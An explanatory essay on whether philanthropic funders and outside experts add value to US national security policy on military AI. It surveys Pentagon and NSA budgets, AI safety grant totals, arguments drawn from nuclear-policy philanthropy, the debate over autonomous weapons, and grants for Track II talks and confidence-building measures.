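# The marginal value of outside funders and experts in national security policy on AI

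## Who works on AI in national security, and who pays

National security policy on AI consists of a government's decisions about how its armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, what limits they accept on it, and how they respond to rivals' AI. In the United States, the president, Congress and a few departments make the formal decisions. Contractors, research institutes, AI companies, think tanks and universities try to inform or sway those decisions, and private foundations fund some of that work. People disagree about how much another private dollar or outside expert adds when the government already spends so much.

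An *outside funder* is a foundation, donor fund or individual that pays for policy work and is not a government or defence contractor. An *outside expert* is someone who studies or advises on security policy while not employed by a government.

### The institutions

The largest actor is the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. Besides awarding contracts, it sets policy for autonomous functions in weapons through Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. The Pentagon also plans to create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For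 Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

On the intelligence side, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects and processes foreign electronic communications. An executive order of June 2026 also made its director responsible for deciding which commercial AI models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days of access to these models before release. On the civilian side, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps set the classified tests, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute, writes guidelines for evaluating models.

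Federally funded research centres do much of the government's technical thinking. These are private non-profit bodies, or parts of them, that do research for the government under long-term contract. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, published a policy memo on them as part of *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The memo's examples include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. The sponsoring agency pays the centre, restricts its outside work and can expect full disclosure of what it does. In return, the centre works on highly classified projects that almost no university or think tank will ever see.

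Contractors build and sell the systems. The new venture-backed firms get most of the press attention but less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars, according to Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he was arguing for more spending on such software. His account is still useful on how commands pay for it. Two presidential directives in June 2026 ordered the security agencies to adopt AI quickly, but the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed had no dedicated line for the software. Commands mostly buy it from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts.

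AI companies are also suppliers, but they bargain over how the government may use what it buys. Anthropic's terms of service ruled out uses the Pentagon wanted, such as battlefield management and weapons development, while Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to permit all lawful uses, Michael told the senators. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to press reports, the White House chief of staff then overruled the Pentagon on Anthropic's contract with the NSA. The Cipher Brief reported that the revised contract restricts the use of the company's tools on data about American citizens. Suppliers can withhold something officials badly want, which gives them a kind of leverage that think tanks lack.

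Think tanks and university centres produce analysis, train people and bring officials together with researchers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has studied controls built into AI chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers. Both have received money from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, advises donors and makes grants, mostly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

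Other funders are smaller, and some work mainly outside the United States. Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister foundation, concentrates on Europe and Asia and refuses money from governments and from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### How far outside is "outside"?

RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force through the early nuclear age, is hard to classify as either inside or outside government. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025. Slightly more than half, about $243 million, came from the Pentagon, the Army, the Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security and other national security agencies. Nearly a fifth came from foundations ($32.2 million) and other contributions ($59.2 million). Private companies paid $2.9 million.

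RAND receives both government and philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who put the money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Matheny had worked in the White House, at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He would have counted as an official in some years and an outside expert in others, with much the same knowledge throughout.

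Governments also fund the kind of research that philanthropies support. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay universities about $1.5 million per award to study how to interpret and control AI models. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a similar fund, without government money, that four AI companies and several philanthropies paid into.

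By the definition above, a MITRE engineer and a professor on a foundation grant are both outside experts, but they are unlikely to have the same independence or the same access. For any particular piece of work, knowing who paid for it and whether that payer could have stopped it is more informative than knowing that an outside expert produced it.

### The official money

For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for about $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control (the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the military services). It also asked for about $54 billion for autonomous systems. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had enacted neither request.

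Most of this money would go on machines. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes one part of the AI request, $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres, supercomputers and graphics processors. The transcript of the Pentagon's April budget briefing, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, gives a figure of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics in contested areas. Most of that was apparently for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and fields drones in large numbers. Senator Joni Ernst said at the May hearing that the group's budget would go from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

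The administration requested nearly $1.5 trillion for defence overall. Only about $1.1 trillion of that was to come through regular spending bills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s budget director defends White House plan for massive boost* (2026). The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass certain budget measures. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places both the $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the reconciliation part. If the $46 billion is included in the $58.5 billion for AI, as seems likely, close to nine-tenths of the combined request for drones and AI depends on a bill that Congress has not passed.

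Republican appropriators disliked the plan from the start. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved its own defence bill with $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group, and its members called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft in November. Their summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against drones, including an additional $3 billion for the same group. In their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they also complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

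Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections before that draft appeared. On December 5 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that the reconciliation bill was probably no longer viable, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion by "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The government is running on a stopgap law that holds spending near last year's level. That law expires on December 11, and the White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in an extension to March 31, as Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) explains. Akin, a law firm, highlights defence items on the list for submarines, munitions, a battleship, carrier redesign, missile defence and military health, but none for AI or drones.

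Any comparison of private with public spending therefore depends heavily on which official figure is used. The request for autonomous systems alone is nearly nine times what the Senate draft would provide for drones and counter-drone work combined.

### The outside money

The most complete current count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a charitable grants platform, updated on November 1. Its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

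These sums are rough. The $409 million is everything that two Coefficient funds gave in 2025, including $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some money is counted twice, once when Coefficient gives it to a smaller grantmaker and again when that grantmaker passes it on. In the 2026 column, the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, because the foundation has published no list of its AI grants. The $200 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

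Other estimates differ partly because they define AI safety differently. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. At the low end, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts a forecasting model from $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025, well under half of Manifund's total for that year. At the high end, Coefficient estimated in 2025 that climate philanthropy was $9–15 billion, about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, when Coefficient's own technical programme was less than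 half its 2025 size. Spending is clearly rising and has probably tripled in a year.

None of these counts separates national security policy from the rest, and much of the money pays for laboratory research and training with no military subject. There seems to be no published total for military AI. The individual grants that turn up are small. The Packard Foundation, a large Californian philanthropy, gave $150,000 in 2026 for a Council on Foreign Relations initiative on AI and security, focused on the ethics of AI in war and surveillance (Packard Foundation, *Council on Foreign Relations*, 2026). It gave another $450,000 over two years for meetings of leading scientists from different countries (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, 2026). Such meetings resemble Track II dialogue, which is unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries.

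The $1.85 billion is less than 2 percent of the roughly $112 billion that the administration requested. Congress is likely to spend less than the request, and philanthropists spend less than $1.85 billion on security policy, so the ratio is a poor guide to neglectedness, meaning how few resources already go to a problem.

### What "adding value" means

Even exact funding totals would not show *marginal value*, which is the good done by the next dollar or person added, rather than the average good done by those already at work. For example, a centre with twenty excellent analysts of drone policy may gain very little from a twenty-first.

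*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contribution. If a think tank proposes a rule in March, and the Pentagon adopts the same rule in June using a draft its own lawyers finished in January, the think tank's counterfactual impact is close to zero, even if its proposal was good.

*Displacement* occurs when outside money or staff replace what a government or another donor would have supplied anyway. A donor who gives a think tank $1 million that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have given in effect frees $1 million for Coefficient to spend elsewhere. But a new donor can also increase what others give. Coefficient has pointed out that some grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can release roughly another dollar from Coefficient's main backers. It also estimated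 that it could usually offer new donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant its main backers would make. That estimate directly concerns marginal value, but Coefficient was recruiting donors when it made it.

*Leverage* means spending a small amount to change how a much larger public budget or power is used. For instance, the FAS memo recommends that the Pentagon have federally funded research centres test AI models, at a cost of perhaps $30–75 million in the first year. If officials took that advice, one fellowship would have redirected many times its own cost. Donors sometimes also use the word for attracting other donors' money, which is a different and usually smaller effect.

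People disagree about how much difference outside funders and experts make in practice. Some think they add little, because governments already employ so many people and spend so much on military AI that one more private dollar or expert changes almost nothing. Others think they can add a great deal, because a few decisions direct very large public budgets, and a modest sum spent on the right question or person can shift those decisions. Some critics believe outsiders do harm, by winning changes that make the world more dangerous or by bending public policy towards the preferences of a few donors.

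## The case that outsiders add little

Few authors have argued in print that outside funders and experts generally add little to security policy. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, noticed this when he wrote about autonomous weapons in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020). He wrote that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, seemed to think the subject a poor use of donors' attention, but he had not seen anyone argue this in detail or in writing. The strongest version of the case combines arguments from several people who each made part of it, often about nuclear weapons. Most of them also named things that donors should pay for.

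### Crowding

If people already spend heavily on a problem, they have presumably funded the best projects first, and the next dollar goes to something worse. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, applied this reasoning to people as well as money in *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016). It welcomed the attention that governments and think tanks already gave to nuclear security, but thought this made it harder for one more person to influence the outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear war* put current spending at $1–10 billion a year, a range that depends heavily on which government programmes one counts.

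On this view, a government that asks for more than $100 billion for AI and drones has surely already paid for the most useful testing, war-gaming and legal analysis, which would cost only a few million dollars. The argument holds only if officials share donors' goals and are free to fund this work.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked into how much outsiders add to nuclear weapons policy. Its review, *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, was deliberately quick, based on conversations with 12 people and some reading. American foundations were spending about $30 million a year on nuclear weapons issues, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, was requesting $12.6 billion, including $1.9 billion for non-proliferation.

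The reviewers were unsure how much additional philanthropy could do for American and Russian arms reductions. The people they consulted saw few openings, and both arsenals had shrunk fairly steadily since the end of the Cold War, which suggested they might go on shrinking without new grants. The world total kept falling, from about 16,300 warheads in the review to about 12,500 in 2023, but both totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so the fall is weak evidence that either country was giving up weapons it could still use.

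The reviewers also found plenty of people already working on South Asia, where their interviewees thought nuclear war was most likely, and on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. So the most dangerous problem was not necessarily the best place for a new grant.

They did not conclude that the whole field had enough funding, however. Very little foundation money went to policy work outside the United States, and several people told them that US advocacy was short of funds too. As far as they could tell, the US government gave at most limited support to policy research, advanced training, advocacy and Track II dialogue, so its billions of dollars for warheads and radiation detectors had not crowded out these activities. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar point in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*. He agreed that defence departments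 do a lot to prevent nuclear war, but thought that only philanthropists could fund certain work, such as lobbying that ought not to start inside a government.

A sceptic can reply that some gaps stay open because they are hard to fill. The larger gap in the 2015 review was abroad, where an American foundation would have struggled to find partners, understand local politics and check on its grants.

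The crowding argument would fail for military AI if outsiders found a cheap, useful project that officials knew about and could have funded but didn't. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works mainly on securing nuclear material, told Open Philanthropy about a case that comes close. Her organisation helped Serbia return poorly secured material to Russia, and the US government then set up a programme that spent billions on similar projects. But she was describing her own organisation's success, and American officials had helped with the Serbian project, so they were evidently already interested.

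### Secrets and feasibility

An outsider who proposes a limit on a targeting system usually does not know the system's error rate, the rules for using it or which limits commanders have already tried and dropped. Officials know these things or can find them out. Robert Einhorn, an arms control specialist at the Brookings Institution, described a similar problem in nuclear policy in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Robert Einhorn, November 10, 2014*. He said that governments treat their nuclear policies as highly sensitive, base them on compelling national interests and usually pursue them in secret, which makes the field difficult for philanthropy.

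In *Who Influences Whom?* (Brookings, 2014), Jeremy Shapiro satirizes the private roundtables at which senior American officials ask think-tank experts for advice. Shapiro had taken part both as an official and as an expert. The official in his account nods appreciatively while believing that every idea he hears is politically impossible, already under way, or both. He holds the meeting because the experts will soon be writing op-eds and talking to reporters about his policy, and he wants them to give him the benefit of the doubt.

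Shapiro's evidence is anecdotal, and it also partly supports the opposite view. A very busy official gives these experts most of an hour because they affect how Congress and the public will judge him. That is a kind of influence, although it comes much more from their standing as critics than from their ideas.

Outside advice is redundant only where secret information decides the question and the officials who hold it have the time and skill to use it. Officials may lack that skill. Stephen Del Rosso of the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that funds nuclear policy work, wrote in a 2023 policy brief for CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, that some of Donald Trump's first-term appointees had so little policy experience that they quietly welcomed help from think tanks. He also wrote that working-level contact with the Pentagon continued. Carnegie funds think tanks, so Del Rosso had some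 interest in finding them useful, but his claim that some political appointees lacked expertise is plausible.

Outsiders can also hear things that officials cannot. Xenia Wickett worked at the US National Security Council before moving to Chatham House, a British think tank. Foreign officials gave her very different answers after she left government, according to an article by Justin Logan of the Cato Institute.

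AI weakens the secrecy argument in another way, because companies and universities developed most of the technology. The US government now asks AI developers for early access to their strongest models, which it would hardly need if its own laboratories were ahead. Officials still know far more than outsiders about operations, intelligence and what allies will accept. Declassified records are the best test of how much this advantage matters. They would seriously weaken the secrecy argument if they showed officials adopting an option that nobody inside government had considered, or outsiders judging a danger correctly when better-informed officials got it wrong.

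### Governments' own reasons for caution

Governments have strong reasons to fix weapons that fire on their own side or that an enemy can hack, even without prompting from a foundation, because such faults lose battles. Kyle Bogosian used this argument against campaigns for a ban on AI weapons in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected militaries to reject any system that made serious errors much more often than soldiers do. He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he was starting a research proposal for the Army Research Office.

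He developed the argument two years later in *On AI weapons*, written under his forum name (kbog, 2019). He reasoned that no army would field a machine that could not tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones, and that a machine that could do so could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. He thought militaries would also worry enough about hacking, and would update their rules on responsibility for accidents in the time it would take to negotiate a ban.

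A machine that can recognize friendly troops may not be able to recognize civilians. Friendly troops wear known uniforms and can carry radio beacons, whereas insurgents and civilians often dress alike, so a machine could reliably spare its own side and still shoot civilians. One reader of the 2017 post raised a different problem, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped push American share prices down by around 10 percent within minutes before they recovered. Automated weapons might make fewer small mistakes than soldiers but, very occasionally, an enormous one. Bogosian answered that soldiers also behave unpredictably and that militaries would not want a system with frequent serious errors. His answer is more convincing for common failures than for rare ones, which a military may not discover in testing.

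A government's self-interest protects the public from a risk the government takes only if the government would bear most of the loss and can see the fault in time to fix it. Friendly fire meets both conditions fairly well, but a small rise in the chance of war between two nuclear powers meets neither, because much of the loss would fall on other countries and nobody can observe the rise directly. Giving What We Can's *Improving nuclear security* makes a similar distinction. Nuclear powers have strong interests in keeping control of their weapons, but attempts to reduce the risk of war compete with political pressures, and militaries often have perverse incentives to protect and expand their arsenals.

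Bogosian himself gave an example of a bad incentive. He cited Lyall and Wilson (2009), who found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents because troops behind armour alienate the population. He suspected that democratic governments use armour anyway because voters punish them for losing soldiers, and he expected autonomous weapons to have the same drawback.

To refute the argument about self-interest, a historian would need to find a hazard that a military knew about and could have removed cheaply, but left in place until outsiders forced it to act. Repeated cases of militaries fixing such hazards before any outsider heard of them would strengthen the argument.

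### Politics and events

Even good advice may make no difference if elections, wars and foreign leaders decide policy. Carl Robichaud, who ran nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, gave an example in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014*. President Obama wanted fewer nuclear weapons and lower alert levels, but could not proceed unless Russia did the same, and Vladimir Putin was firmly opposed. Robichaud thought that even the best American advocacy campaign would not change Putin's mind.

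Public support at home may not be enough either. Einhorn pointed to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected during the Clinton presidency although much of the public favoured it. He found it hard to imagine Americans becoming more interested in nuclear policy without a serious incident, such as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Grant-makers cannot create the political conditions that would follow such an incident.

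This argument fits poorly with the one about self-interest. If domestic politics can block a treaty that most voters like, it can also stop a government from dealing with a danger it recognises. A sceptic who relies on both arguments has to explain why politics blocks outsiders' proposals but not officials' own precautions.

The sceptic also has to believe that events determine what governments do as well as when they do it, which neither Einhorn nor Robichaud believed. Einhorn thought popular disarmament movements might have helped push the Reagan administration into negotiations. He also said that a 2007 newspaper article in favour of nuclear disarmament, by Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, was very influential, though he named no policy it had changed. He suggested that a foundation organise a similar statement by retired nuclear commanders. Robichaud wanted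 advocacy groups to be ready before the right moment came.

The strongest evidence against the sceptic would be a crisis in which officials had several possible responses and chose one that outsiders had prepared. Robichaud gave the example of the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. He said it would have come much later, if at all, without philanthropy, though his own foundation had funded some of the work behind it.

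### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a full public debate about whether donors should leave a military AI problem alone was a small one on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum's *Autonomous weapon* page lists seven posts, two of them by Bogosian.

In 2019 Bogosian concluded that effort spent opposing lethal autonomous weapons was not justified. He thought the weapons were more likely to do good than harm, although he allowed that one could reasonably be neutral. Much of his case concerned the weapons themselves, and a donor who accepted that part would stop funding the campaign for a ban even if the campaign were certain to win. He made a separate argument about futility, that arms control seems to work only for weapons that states do not consider vital to their security. He wanted outsiders to work instead on the question of who would control such weapons in a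 domestic power struggle, which he considered more important and more neglected.

Aguirre, who read Bogosian's posts only after writing his own, sorted the objections he had heard into three types: the weapons are a net good, they are inevitable, or they are somebody else's problem. He answered the third by arguing that few groups were working on the issue and that American planners risked misjudging it because they lacked advice from AI experts. He also thought an agreement on weapons would give governments practice for the harder job of governing AI systems as capable as people.

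His main argument was about nuclear war. He estimated that a large one would kill 1–7 billion people, and cited estimates of 0.5–20 percent for its probability over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth, say from 10 percent to 11 percent, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million.

Bogosian replied in the comments that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and that if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He accepted that a one-tenth rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought that figure was too pessimistic, partly because countries may find it easier to back down after losing machines than after losing soldiers.

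On his own middle values, however, a small rise in the probability of nuclear war would cancel the whole saving. Four billion deaths at a 10 percent probability come to 400 million expected deaths, so the probability would need to rise by only about one part in 600. He conceded in the same exchange that escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects. Neither man had evidence precise enough to show that the weapons would raise the risk by that much, or at all.

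They were also a long way from estimating what another dollar would achieve. Aguirre was highly confident that an arms race would be bad for the world, but admitted it was less clear how much anyone could do about it.

The latest round of diplomacy largely fits Bogosian's futility argument. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The next month, after more than a decade of talks on these weapons, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, met in Geneva. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots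 End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties settled for a two-year process in which government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Campaigners can fairly answer that there might have been no process without them, and the result in Geneva is not enough to tell whether they are right. But very broad support among governments there did not overcome the objections of a few military powers. If the experts recommend a binding protocol by 2028 and the United States and Russia accept it, the sceptics will lose one of their best current examples.

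## The case that small outside sums can do a great deal

Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy have argued most fully that small private sums can change security policy, and all three give or raise such sums. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund open to any donor. Longview advises large donors and has its own fund for nuclear weapons policy.

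People who make this case accept that governments spend far more than outside funders, but they think governments neglect the worst dangers. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Founders Pledge argued that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on health security but put disproportionately little into the most destructive threats. Its researchers saw a similar pattern in nuclear war and climate change. If they are right, a donor cannot tell from the size of a defence budget whether anyone is working on a particular danger.

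### How a grant might change policy

Some dangers are nobody's job to study. The managers of an American drone programme and a Chinese one each have to deliver a drone that works, but neither has to find out what the two drones would do if they met in disputed waters. A donor can pay a researcher to study that, and a few hundred thousand dollars may be most of what anyone spends on it.

Founders Pledge also looks for subjects that other donors avoid. In *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, it argued for work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes, such as how to keep the war from growing. It believes philanthropists have severely neglected this work, possibly for ideological reasons. According to its *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the fund's largest grant of 2025 was $400,000 for a project on how to end a nuclear war, led by Jeffrey Lewis of the James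 Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute. But military staffs also plan for what follows a first strike, mostly in secret, so governments may neglect the subject less than foundations do.

Private money can also outlast a budget or a presidency. Congress appropriates most defence money a year at a time, and political appointees usually leave with the president. Alexandra Toma, who led an association of peace and security funders, argued in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) that large multi-year commitments allow innovative work that small, restricted grants do not.

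Yet donors change their minds too. The MacArthur Foundation once supplied about half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security (54 percent of $51.9 million in 2018, by one estimate). Its board then decided that the programme could not meet its main goal, and the foundation wound it down. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group in Washington, objected in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that MacArthur could have moved the money to achievable goals.

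MacArthur's departure prompted Longview Philanthropy to consider nuclear grants, partly because many exceptional people would soon need funding. Toma estimated that the remaining gap would be about $5 million a year after counting new funders such as Longview. This gap is far smaller than MacArthur's former share of the field, so some of the new money may have replaced the old. Toma still considered the field highly neglected.

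Longview hopes to have proposals ready before officials want them, as it explains in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. A researcher drafts a measure in enough detail for a government to adopt, tests it on people who know the bureaucracy, and waits. When a crisis or a new administration creates an opening, officials may have only days to choose, and they tend to choose from existing proposals. Carl Robichaud, who now runs Longview's nuclear programme, recommended this kind of preparation in 2014, citing the Nunn-Lugar Act. Longview's first nuclear grant, $1.6 million in 2022, went to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, mainly to develop and promote weapons purchases and deployments that are less likely to escalate a conflict. A fair estimate of the return on such work has to include the cost of proposals that nobody used.

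Donors also pay for Track II dialogues, unofficial talks that governments can disown. Serving officials sometimes join in a personal capacity, and diplomats then call the talks Track 1.5. A participant can suggest something her government has not endorsed, hear how the other side reacts and report back. Officials can then raise the idea themselves if it was well received, or drop it without their government ever having proposed it.

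In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Founders Pledge added that these talks keep a channel open when official relations break down and let donors influence debate in closed societies where they cannot fund groups directly. Six of the fund's ten grants in 2025, worth about $930,000, were for dialogues or related briefings.

Talks can also spread bad information. Christian Ruhl, who led Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks, suggested that donors choose organisers who do not fall for exaggerated claims, and that organisers rule some topics off-limits and ask for evidence when a participant describes a secret capability. Even accurate information may have no effect. The fund gave $50,000 so that the Brookings and Hoover institutions could brief more American officials on their talks with Chinese experts about AI but, as Jeremy Shapiro described, an official can sit through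 a briefing without meaning to act on any of it.

Training takes longer to affect policy. A donor pays for a course or fellowship, some trainees later join a government, and one of them may help make an important decision years afterwards. In 2025, Founders Pledge's fund gave $100,000 to add advanced AI to a course for arms control negotiators, and $150,000 to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for a government placement in AI and biosecurity. MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. But people who apply to such a programme usually want that sort of job already, so a comparison with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected would be much more informative.

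The largest claims are about steering public money or powers. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* described a $550,000 grant that launched the advocacy group Global Shield, and credited the group with congressional action that led to a RAND assessment of existential risks for the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had already required such an assessment in a law passed in December 2022, so Global Shield's credit depends on what it did before then, or on how it affected the way the department carried out the law.

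A small grant can do a lot of good by moving a much larger government budget to a better use, but the chance that it will succeed is usually a guess. Suppose a $200,000 project has a 1 percent chance of moving $50 million of Pentagon testing money to a use that does 50 percent more good. The expected gain is 1 percent of $50 million, multiplied by one half, or $250,000 worth of testing, which is slightly more than the $200,000 would buy directly. If the chance is really 0.1 percent, the expected gain falls to $25,000 and the project is a poor use of money. If the chance is 1 percent but the new use does only half as much good as the old one, the project would cause an expected loss of $250,000 worth of testing.

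### The 2022 report on military AI

Ruhl applied this way of thinking to weapons in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which he also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022 as *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. He thought the largest organisations in the field were concentrating on humanitarian questions, and some of them on a treaty to ban "killer robots". Few people were studying how military AI might start or widen a war between great powers, and they had even less funding.

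Ruhl called these neglected dangers strategic risks. Autonomous weapons may speed up fighting until commanders have too little time to think. Operators may trust a computer's warning when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Complicated systems have more ways to fail, and a rival may mistake an accident for an attack. Countries competing over military AI may neglect safety, which would matter even more if AI became as capable as people.

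He advised donors to focus on these risks, especially where they affect nuclear weapons, and on the countries most likely to build and use autonomous systems. Talks between two such countries might be a better start than a forum open to everyone. He did not think a binding ban was the most promising goal. He wanted donors to fund research and *confidence-building measures*, steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to predict or harder to misread, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises.

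Others had already written about the idea, with outside funding. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a report on confidence-building measures for military AI in January 2021. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote it, acknowledged in a panel discussion that the Carnegie Corporation had paid for it (*AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures Transcript*). A commission set up by Congress also discussed such measures that year. Founders Pledge could still reasonably say that most earlier writing was abstract and that nobody had worked out the details.

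In 2023 it gave CNAS $100,000 to try, and advised a fund run by Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, to add another $100,000. The money supported a paper on a possible "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" and a workshop where officials, military officers and AI company staff looked for flaws in the proposal. Founders Pledge described the workshop in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

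The paper's most useful contribution was probably its close reading of existing rules. A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China defines a military vessel by referring to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a code for unplanned encounters. The definition seems to leave out uncrewed ships, so an American drone ship and a Chinese one could meet in a crisis without clear rules for either.

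The participants considered several ways to fill such gaps:

- telling the other side where autonomous systems are operating, perhaps over a dedicated hotline
- using standard signals or markings to show how autonomous a machine is
- limiting autonomous systems in particular areas
- declaring that armed machines will not fire first
- sharing findings about accidents and near-accidents.

Signals that a drone is autonomous would be hard to trust, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which a rival cannot check from a distance. CNAS therefore covered all uncrewed systems together. Rules about visible behaviour, such as how close a drone may come to a ship, look much easier to enforce than promises about software.

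Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution then ran an exercise set in the South China Sea in 2030. Groups played out the same crisis with different measures already in place, and Founders Pledge thought the exercise uncovered several weaknesses in the proposals.

One participant said that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for such systems than in all previous history, and Founders Pledge agreed in its account. This is hard to believe, because forty people working for eight hours would put in 320 hours, or about eight weeks of work by one person, and the 2021 CNAS report alone could easily have taken longer. The participant may still be right that the subject had received very little attention for its importance.

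More money has arrived since. The Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and several global risks, including nuclear weapons and military autonomy (*FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). That is more than seven times what the CNAS project received, though it covers more subjects. Ruhl's 2022 judgement of the field's neglect is therefore no longer a reliable guide for donors.

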